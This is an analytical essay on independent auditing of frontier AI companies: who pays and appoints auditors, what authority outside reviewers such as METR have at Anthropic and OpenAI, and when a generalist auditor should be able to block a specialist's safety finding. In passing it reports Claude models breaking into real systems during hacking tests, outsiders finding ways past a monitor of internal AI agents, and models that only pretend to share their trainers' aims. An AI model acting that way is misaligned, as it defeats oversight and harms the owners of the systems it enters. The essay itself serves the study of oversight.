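Other remedies change who pays the auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, which Anthropic has also endorsed. Pooled payment doesn't help much if the company still picks the auditor, because a lenient auditor gets more work no matter who pays. California's advisers therefore asked the state to consider assigning evaluations itself.

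Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, provide evidence that such changes can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment with the state's environmental regulator and about 470 plants. Roughly half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

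Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely emissions varied among them.

The plants were assigned to the two systems by chance, so the new rules almost certainly caused the difference. But the experiment tested those rules as a package, so it can't show that pooled payment or random assignment of auditors would have worked alone. The repeated readings may have been essential, since an auditor whom nobody checks can copy last year's figures regardless of who pays. A regulator using this approach for AI should also repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, which would cost little for automated question sets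 but a lot for uplift studies.

The experiment also did not test expertise. Measuring chimney emissions is routine, and a second team can repeat the measurements to check whether the first reported them truthfully. The Gujarat auditors failed mainly by reporting what their clients wanted. An AI auditor might instead make an honest mistake, such as approving a test that measures the wrong step in making a weapon, and paying that auditor from a pool wouldn't help.

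A state that assigned auditors at random would have to draw only from those qualified for the hazard in question. If only two groups qualified, the company could guess fairly well who would audit it, and each group would know it had a good chance of auditing the same company again the next year.

### A public body with a roster of specialists

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied how governments and private auditors divide the work in nine auditing regimes from other industries. Nearly all the regimes were American, and they covered fields including civil aircraft, radio equipment, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The researchers split each audit into three tasks: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

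Government agencies were more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and judging the auditors. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors.

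Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these points, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could handle governance audits, security audits, and tests that only require prompting a model. A public body could keep a pool of firms and appoint them to audits according to their expertise.

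Having a public body appoint the specialists eases several conflicts of interest. A specialist appointed by the state doesn't need the developer's goodwill to be invited back. If the law also guarantees access, the developer can't quietly shut out a critic. The public body can use a former lab employee for one narrow question while its own staff, who own no shares in the developer and sell it no services, keep control of the report.

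However, the nine cases are weak evidence that it would work. Stein and colleagues describe who audits under what conditions, and they say they did not measure how effective the audits were. They assume, plausibly, that a regime works better when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's risks. But heavy government involvement in aviation audits doesn't show that aviation is safe because of it. With nine regimes and about as many factors that might explain the differences between them, other explanations could fit too.

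A public body would also have to recruit auditing staff. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds, as in nuclear safety. It would compete with other employers for a small pool of specialists, and AI companies can usually pay more. A roster reduces the number of specialists the government has to employ. Stein and colleagues advise private auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields, so the public body could send a biosecurity group to one question and a cyber group to another without needing either to cover every subject. But the government would still need staff who could understand each group's findings.

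## What authority do outside reviewers have in AI companies now?

AI companies currently choose their own outside reviewers and decide how to respond to the reviewers' objections. At Anthropic and OpenAI, specialist safety staff assess how dangerous a model is, but executives make the final decision and can reject the specialists' advice. Outside reviewers can advise and sometimes publish, but neither company lets them override the executives' decision. The nearest thing to an exception is an Anthropic rule that gives a group of trustees a veto in one situation.

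### How Anthropic reaches a determination

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It does so in four steps:

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, usually along with some trusted outsiders.
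3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The specialists' assessment is therefore not final until two executives accept it, and those executives could conclude that a model is safer or more dangerous than the company's biologists think. A specialist who disagreed could not overturn the decision, but the objection would be hard to hide. The board and the Trust see the internal feedback, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

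The trustees' veto applies when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models pose much the same risks. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't require the trustees to know anything about pathogens or cyber attacks, so trustees who are probably generalists can block a decision about a specialist subject. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the marginal risk argument matters enough to trigger the veto. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could argue instead that the absolute risk is low.

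Anthropic also sets its own danger thresholds. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Both changes may well be improvements, but they show that Anthropic can change the audit criteria from one report to the next with its board's approval.

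### When Anthropic must call in outsiders

Anthropic must obtain an external review only if its Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and leaves so much out of the public version that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

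The first condition is circular because Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. If its specialists or executives wrongly put a model below the threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to let an outsider check that finding. So far, it has invited METR to review its reports anyway.

Anthropic's outside reviewers need significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The company particularly wants them to know how such evaluations can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

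Anthropic also wants reviewers who don't depend entirely on work from it and similar companies, so that they can be candid. METR seems to meet this requirement. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, it still needs companies to give it access.

A generalist auditor would not qualify for this work but could do another job in the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check doesn't cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right, and the policy doesn't require the third party to have any particular expertise. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but the division shouldn't be too strict, since METR, a specialist reviewer, found a record-keeping flaw, the missing survey answer behind Anthropic's February report.

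Anthropic gives external reviewers an almost complete Risk Report. It may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions. But its policy doesn't guarantee them access to the test results and internal messages behind the report, and without those they can do little more than judge whether the report's argument is coherent.

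The timing also makes it harder for reviewers to change a decision. Executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of those two bodies. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

The reviewer publishes an opinion on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether any key claim is wrong and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. The review also covers whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic doesn't promise to reply, correct the report or delay a model. The reviewers' power is to disagree publicly,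 and Anthropic intends their reviews to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees. Anthropic could turn this into a comply-or-explain arrangement with little effort by promising to answer each disagreement in writing.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February version by the research group GovAI, says the Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

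### What METR's reviews changed

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

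In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the second version generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the second.

METR's review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, published in May, has two versions. In the original, METR objected to how Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer. It dropped this objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design and of the reasoning, and its suggestion that future surveys offer an answer such as "<1%".

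The outside reviewers expected to win on the fact that was easiest to check, but most of the disagreement about what the evidence implied remained. Neither result affected whether people could use Opus 4.6. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when the model had already been public for months.

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. It replied that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if AI systems ran every experiment and people only chose the direction. METR rated itself "uncertain" about whether Anthropic's premise was enough to call the risk low. Six months later, it found that research at Anthropic had accelerated greatly even though people were still in charge of it.

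Before that, METR staff reviewed another section of the August 2026 Risk Report, on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

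### The dispute over Anthropic's pace of research

The sharpest disagreement came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had much better evidence this time. It spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index that combines benchmark scores. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated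 that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate deserves much less weight, for the reasons METR gave in May when it criticised such surveys.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires the rate of progress to double. Automating research must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and its interval includes values on both sides of 2, so there is the same kind of doubt as in the invented uplift study.

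Two details of the rule make it easier to argue that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed. It also compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI, whereas METR compared it with the rate before October 2025. If AI was already helping before then, progress without AI would have been slower, and the ratio under Anthropic's rule would be higher than METR's. METR's Ajeya Cotra compared her colleagues' findings with the policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

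If Anthropic accepted this view, its models would count as highly capable, and any heavily redacted Risk Report about them would need an external review. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, its policy would commit it to delaying development and release as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. But METR's opinion doesn't trigger these duties, which depend on Anthropic's own conclusion that it has crossed the threshold.

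Readers can't fully judge who is right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but the public still has to trust METR about a good deal, as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic.

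The access seems to have changed the outsiders' minds. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They are among the best-informed people outside the companies, which suggests that even specialist auditors can badly misjudge a company's internal models unless they examine them closely.

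The review was also late. It assessed the models as they stood on 15 July, but did so 113 days later, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models. Even an auditor with the power to override would have been ruling on an outdated position.

### OpenAI's advisers and executives

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a similar decision process. In the April 2025 version, staff test a model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI employees appointed by the company's leadership. The group judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, can accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without waiting for it. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

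OpenAI decides when to involve outside reviewers. It arranges independent tests if it judges that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask outside experts for their opinion on the evidence, which it considers along with other information. Outside reviewers therefore have the lowest level of authority, which is to comment privately.

OpenAI has sometimes accepted more than this. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing both comes close to "comply or explain", a rule that a company must either follow advice or say publicly why it didn't. OpenAI also let METR publish an account of the Hugging Face attack in 2026.

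### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, and so could raise an objection before the executives decide. That would fix one of the main weaknesses in Anthropic's review process. But working inside the company doesn't by itself give the evaluator a vote, and an evaluator who works alongside the safety team for long enough may begin to think like its members.

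METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic look like an early example, although to publish on 5 November METR must have started by about 20 August, some three weeks before the pledge. The pledge may have improved the terms for reviewers. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed their terms before Anthropic announced its plans for independent evaluators. They didn't get the access it described, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic had a veto over their review, whereas METR mentions only a right to redact non-public information from the November publications.

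One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. METR announced in October that they had found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic in the spring and found several there. This kind of review depends much less on formal authority, because once an outsider shows that an attack gets past the monitor, the company's specialists can't dispute that it works, though they can still argue about how serious it is.

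### The evaluators' letter

In their September open letter, the evaluators demanded full editorial control and equal access, which are stronger terms than any of these. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

METR's contracts now give it somewhat more editorial control. The companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI that companies use internally, had no right to approve the industry-level publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, but warned that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

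Giving an evaluator full control over what it publishes is harder to defend when it has seen everything. If Anthropic is right that the redacted evidence could help competitors build powerful models faster, publishing it might be dangerous. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hide it, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. California's proposal that the state receive unredacted findings would address this problem, because officials could see whether a redaction concealed a trade secret or an embarrassing disagreement.

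### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed it.

An AI auditor could benefit from access to a board committee. In listed companies, outside accountants report to a committee of directors, not to the managers whose figures they check. If an AI auditor thought the chief executive had wrongly dismissed a danger, the auditor could tell such a committee, which can overrule the chief executive. But a voluntary accord gives the auditor no way to make the directors act.

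### How much power each arrangement gives

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What the company controls | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Publish any disagreement | Whether its models trigger a review; confidential information | Published dissent |
| METR's reviews of May and October 2026 | Publish, unless Anthropic objects | Redactions and a veto, neither of which it used | Published dissent, with permission |
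| METR's assessment of November 2026 | Publish conclusions and disclose that redactions exist | Redaction of non-public information | Published dissent |
| Expert opinions under OpenAI's 2025 framework | Advise the Safety Advisory Group | Whether to ask, and what to do with the answer | Private comment |
| White House Accord | Audit the company | Whether to keep a voluntary promise | Depends on the terms each company adopts |
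| Anthropic's Trust, if marginal risk is central | Refuse to approve the Risk Report | How it argues for going ahead | A veto, held by trustees and not by auditors |

Reviewers can matter more than their place in the table suggests, because preparing records for an outsider can lead a company's specialists to correct their own findings. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In August, while putting transcripts together for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

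Some people worry that compulsory audits would weaken this kind of influence. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when a law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will test their models mainly to reassure the public unless the law is strict. The fourth incident fits O'Shaughnessy's view a little better, but Anthropic had already disclosed three break-ins and was under unusual scrutiny, and a company with more to hide might not have invited METR.

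### Defending the company's specialists

Executives at both companies can already overrule their own specialists, and they have commercial reasons to do so. An auditor may therefore end up supporting the specialists against the executives, although people debating auditors' role usually imagine an outsider disputing the specialists' views.

Suppose the biologists in the invented uplift study had concluded that the model might well exceed the twofold threshold, and the chief executive had released it anyway because the best estimate was only 1.3. A generalist auditor could check whether the biologists had recorded their finding before the decision, whether the 95% interval reached 2.3, and whether the chief executive had given a reason for setting the finding aside. Publishing the results of these checks would make the chief executive answer for the decision.

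To do so, the auditor has to know that the biologists objected. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the February report when METR reviewed it. But under Anthropic's policy, internal feedback goes only to the executives, the board and the Trust. External reviewers are guaranteed only the Risk Report, which the executives may have approved over their own experts' objections. A right to see the internal feedback would let reviewers find out when that had happened.

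## Should a generalist be able to overturn a specialist's finding?

An auditor can defend a company's biologists against its chief executive without knowing more biology than they do. It is much harder to decide what should happen when the auditor thinks the biologists are wrong. The answer depends on how well an outsider can recognize an expert's mistakes, and on how much harm would come from overturning a correct finding or letting a wrong one stand.

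### How a non-expert can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone who remains a novice can reasonably believe one expert over another. He thought it was sometimes possible, and listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
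- what other experts think of their competence, including any credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Most of this evidence is only useful for comparing experts. An auditor who hears only from the company's biologists has little to compare, so consulting an outside biologist first would help.

Novices can't check most of the steps in an expert's argument, but they can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. According to Goldman, an expert who rebuts every objection probably knows more than an opponent who leaves objections unanswered. This is a weak sign, because a novice may not be able to tell a good rebuttal from one that only sounds good. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An auditor can reduce the effect of polished delivery by having the biologists exchange arguments in writing and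 keeping a list of unanswered objections.

Agreement among experts can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, even if the guru is usually right. Another expert's agreement is informative only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the company's lead biologist is right to call a model safe. Agreement from a colleague who would back her nine times out of ten, whether she was right or wrong, leaves that chance at 95%. Agreement from an outside biologist who would back her nine times out of ten if she were right, but only three times out of ten if she were wrong, raises it to about 98%. Ten signatures from one safety team may therefore be hardly better evidence than one, if its members would back her whether or not she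 was right.

In discussing experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. The gap is large enough to justify some caution about safety findings from a company's own staff, though it doesn't prove that the money changed the conclusions. Companies might sponsor research on their more promising drugs.

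Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Safety findings rarely get such a clear test. A dangerous model may do no damage in its first year because nobody tried to misuse it. An auditor could ask specialists for predictions that are easier to check, such as what a larger uplift study will find, and record how often they are right.

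A generalist auditor needn't be a complete novice in the specialist's field. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish "contributory" expertise, which is enough to contribute to a science, from "interactional" expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. According to a review of their later book in *American Scientist*, Harry Collins learned to discuss gravitational waves well enough to pass for an expert while studying the physicists who search for them, although he couldn't do the experiments or the mathematics.

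An auditor with interactional expertise in biosecurity would know what to ask about an uplift study and would be more likely to recognise an evasive answer. Collins and Evans also describe "referred" expertise, which the manager of a large scientific project has from working in a related science. Someone who had run clinical trials would have referred expertise for uplift studies. These auditors could follow the biologists' reasoning and find weak points in it, but probably couldn't estimate the danger better than the biologists.

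### Leaving technical substance to the specialists

The most cautious rule would have auditors check procedure and defer to the specialists on everything technical. Anthropic's yearly check of whether it followed its own policy and the certification of AI management systems both work roughly this way.

Collins and Evans provide the best argument for deference, although they were writing about science, not audits. They hold that in highly specialised sciences, only the small group of researchers directly involved should settle what is true. These researchers constantly criticise one another, so they are slow to become certain. People a little further away hear a condensed version and become certain too soon. An auditor who reads a 40-page summary of a year's work is in a similar position, and might reject a sound finding because of a problem that the biologists solved months ago.

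However, a company's biologists are only a few members of the scientific community that Collins and Evans have in mind, and they all have the same employer. Rival scientists may never get to criticise their unpublished findings about a new model. The company's biologists may also share assumptions that none of them thinks to question.

Official experts can overlook outsiders who know more than they do, as Collins and Evans illustrate with a case that Brian Wynne studied. Radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hills in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists were reluctant to take advice from the local sheep farmers, who knew a lot about how sheep and rainwater behaved there. An auditor who asked whether the scientists had consulted the right people could have helped without knowing much about radioactivity.

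Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, expertise won't prevent a safety team from finding what it expects to find. But the auditor has the same biases, so this is a better argument for having a second check than for preferring the auditor's judgment.

Auditors who only check procedure may end up checking little besides paperwork. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a gap between what people expected of audits and what audits could do. Value-for-money audits were meant to assess outcomes and whether policies worked, but in practice they tended to focus on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency, according to a summary of his research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. An AI auditor could likewise count completed uplift studies without asking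 whether they measured the right thing. Brundage and colleagues also worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, rather than only validating those the company selected.

In the invented uplift example, the group with the model did 1.3 times as well as the group without it, and the 95% interval included the company's twofold danger threshold. An auditor who checked only procedure would confirm that the study took place and that the company reported it correctly. The auditor could object to the interval only if statistics counted as procedure rather than technical substance.

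It makes more sense for a generalist auditor to defer to specialists on particular claims than on whole findings. For example, the auditor has good reason to defer to biologists about which step in making a biological weapon is hardest, but not about what a 95% interval means.

### Letting the auditor override the company

The strongest argument for letting auditors overrule specialists is that non-specialists at AI companies already do. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI may know little about pathogens, yet they can reject their safety teams' advice. An auditor may know no more than these executives, but doesn't profit from the model's release.

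Collins and Evans point out that political decisions usually have to be made before scientists agree, and the same is true of decisions about releasing a model. A company can ignore an adviser whose timing or conclusions are inconvenient, but it would have to resolve an objection from an auditor with the power to overrule the company.

Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic's June 2026 framework and California's November proposals all stop short of giving auditors this power.

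One serious difficulty is that an auditor who overturns a finding needs another to replace it. In the uplift example, the study doesn't support a finding that the model is dangerous. If the auditor declared it dangerous anyway, the company might spend months on biological safeguards it didn't need and neglect a more serious risk of cyberattacks.

Rejecting a finding takes less knowledge than replacing it, since one serious gap can be enough to defeat an argument. Stopping a model that the specialists consider safe is also very different from clearing one that they consider dangerous, and an auditor with a full override could do either.

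### What each kind of mistake costs

A simple calculation helps to separate these two powers. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how auditors perform. Let:

- p be the chance that a finding of safety is wrong
- d be the chance that the auditor catches such an error
- f be the chance that the auditor wrongly rejects a sound finding of safety
- H be the cost of a wrong release
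- D be the cost of a needless delay.

For each finding of safety, an auditor with the power to block prevents a wrong release with probability p·d, which saves H. The auditor causes a needless delay with probability (1 − p)·f, which costs D. On average, the power to block pays if

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·D.

Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.4 and f = 0.1. Out of 100 findings of safety, five are wrong, and the auditor catches two of those. The auditor also blocks 9.5 of the 95 sound findings, causing 4.75 needless delays for every wrong release prevented. More than four in five of this auditor's objections are mistaken, but the power to block is still worth having if H exceeds 4.75 times D.

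H is the average cost of a wrong release, which could be far below the cost of the worst disaster. If one wrong release in 100 caused $10 billion of damage and the others caused none, H would be $100 million. If D, the cost of a needless delay, were $10 million, H would be ten times D, and the power to block would save more than it cost.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Findings of safety that are wrong (p) | Errors the auditor catches (d) | Sound findings the auditor rejects (f) | Blocking pays if H exceeds |
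|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 4.75 × D |
| 1% | 40% | 10% | 24.75 × D |
| 15% | 40% | 10% | 1.4 × D |
| 5% | 70% | 10% | 2.7 × D |
| 5% | 40% | 30% | 14.25 × D |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 19 × D |

Nobody knows how often specialists are wrong about frontier models, and a company is not a neutral judge of how often its own specialists are wrong. If they were wrong only 1% of the time, the company would have a reasonable case against giving this auditor a veto, unless mistaken releases would be very harmful.

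The last row of the table describes an auditor with no insight, who blocks one finding in ten whether or not it is sound. If even this auditor's vetoes do more good than harm, the company's findings are too unreliable given the stakes, and the company should delay every model until its tests improve, whatever the auditor thinks.

The power to reverse a finding of danger needs a separate condition. Let q be the chance that such a finding is a false alarm, e the chance that the auditor reverses a false alarm, and g the chance that the auditor reverses a correct finding of danger. Reversing a false alarm saves D, and reversing a correct finding costs H, assuming that the company then releases the model. The power to reverse pays if

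q·e·D > (1 − q)·g·H.

A higher H strengthens the case for the power to block and weakens the case for the power to reverse. Suppose the auditor is as good at judging when to reverse as when to block, so that e = 0.4 and g = 0.1. Even if half of all findings of danger were false alarms, the power to reverse would be worthwhile only if H were less than four times D. If H were ten times D, more than 71% of findings of danger would have to be false alarms for the power to be worthwhile.

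Both powers can be worth granting if the specialists are very cautious and the auditor is very good at recognising false alarms. If half the findings of danger were false alarms and the auditor reversed only 2% of the correct findings, the limit on H would rise from four times D to 20 times D. It can therefore make sense to grant one power and not the other, but this isn't always the case.

Incentives usually strengthen the case for treating findings of danger differently from findings of safety. A safety team that finds its employer's model dangerous is going against the employer's commercial interest, so Goldman's reasoning about bias implies that this finding deserves more trust than a finding of safety from the same team. But specialists who expect blame for a disaster and no credit for a smooth release may raise too many false alarms.

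### Blocking a finding of safety but never reversing a finding of danger

With numbers like these, the best option is to let the auditor block findings of safety but not reverse findings of danger. Some existing arrangements resemble this. A European notified body can keep some products off the market by refusing a certificate, but can't make a manufacturer sell them. In one situation, Anthropic's trustees can refuse to approve a Risk Report.

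American judges have a similar power over scientific evidence. As Goldman describes, they can stop an expert from testifying if the science behind the testimony seems unreliable. They don't have to produce better science themselves.

In the uplift example, the auditor could block the finding that the model was below the threshold, because the study hadn't ruled out a twofold uplift. The company could then run a larger study or put its biologists' other evidence in writing. If the biologists had instead found the model dangerous, the auditor could publish an opinion that they were overcautious because the best estimate was only 1.3-fold, but the finding would stand.

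Under this rule, the company can still correct false alarms, either by repeating its tests or by having its executives overrule its specialists. It has a strong commercial reason to look for false alarms, so it needs less help from an auditor in finding them than in finding dangers it has missed.

A more worrying objection is that generalists might block findings they don't understand. An auditor who gets blamed for disasters but not for delays has an incentive to object when in doubt. In the table, rejecting 30% of sound findings instead of 10% triples the value of H at which blocking becomes worthwhile. Confident prose could also make a weak safety argument look complete, and the auditor would then fail to block a finding that should be blocked.

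Limiting the grounds for a block would help with the first problem. A generalist auditor could act alone on problems they can check themselves, such as missing evidence, a broken decision rule or a statistical error. To block a model over a dispute about biology, the auditor would need an independent biologist's support. Brundage and colleagues also recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct an auditor's factual errors, which could prevent some mistaken blocks.

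An outside biologist would also help auditors avoid being misled by confident prose, because someone who has done similar experiments is more likely to notice what a fluent report leaves out.

### Making the company comply or explain

Comply or explain would add a duty to reply in writing to the kind of review that METR already publishes.

The advantage of this rule is that the company's specialists can filter out an auditor's mistakes. Suppose the auditor is the same as in the original calculation, and the company accepts 70% of sound objections and 20% of mistaken ones. Out of 100 findings of safety, the rule would prevent 1.4 wrong releases and cause 1.9 needless delays. An auditor with the power to block releases would prevent 2 wrong releases and cause 9.5 needless delays. The rule would be worthwhile if H exceeded about 1.4 times D, but blocking would be better than the rule only if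 H exceeded about 12.7 times D.

These figures assume that the company recognises good arguments and acts on them. If it rejected four out of five objections regardless of merit, the rule would have only a fifth of the effect of blocking. A company under pressure to release could easily behave this way.

In the uplift example, the company might reply that the interval includes a twofold uplift, but that the volunteers failed at a later, harder step. That would be better than no reply, because an outside biologist could check the claim. But most readers would be no better than the auditor at judging the biology, and a long technical reply might satisfy them even if it was wrong. The auditor should at least be able to publish a short response saying which objections the company hasn't answered.

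A written explanation published three months after a model's release can improve the next assessment, but it can't undo any harm the model has already caused.

### Leaving the decision to a second panel or a regulator

An auditor could also be allowed to raise a dispute but not settle it, leaving the decision to a second panel of specialists or a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose one version of this, in the form of arbitration. Stein and colleagues suggest that regulators consider linking audit results to enforcement.

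The best argument for this arrangement is that noticing an open question takes much less knowledge than answering it. The auditor would identify the question and describe it clearly, and people with the right expertise would judge whether it mattered. An auditor with interactional expertise would be well suited to presenting the dispute. Collins and Evans think that when one group of experts can't converse with another, someone who can should represent the first group.

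They also separate technical questions, which specialists should answer, from political ones, in which everyone affected has a say. The uplift dispute involves both. A panel of biologists could decide whether the task resembled the hard part of causing harm. A regulator would be better suited to decide whether the company must be 80% or 95% sure before release, since that depends on how much risk the public should bear.

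Biosecurity is a small field, so the members of a second panel may have trained with the company's biologists and learned the same assumptions. If they would have made the same mistake, their agreement is no further evidence that the finding is right. It would help to include people from neighbouring fields who reached their views in a different way. A regulator without biologists of its own would face the same difficulty as the auditor.

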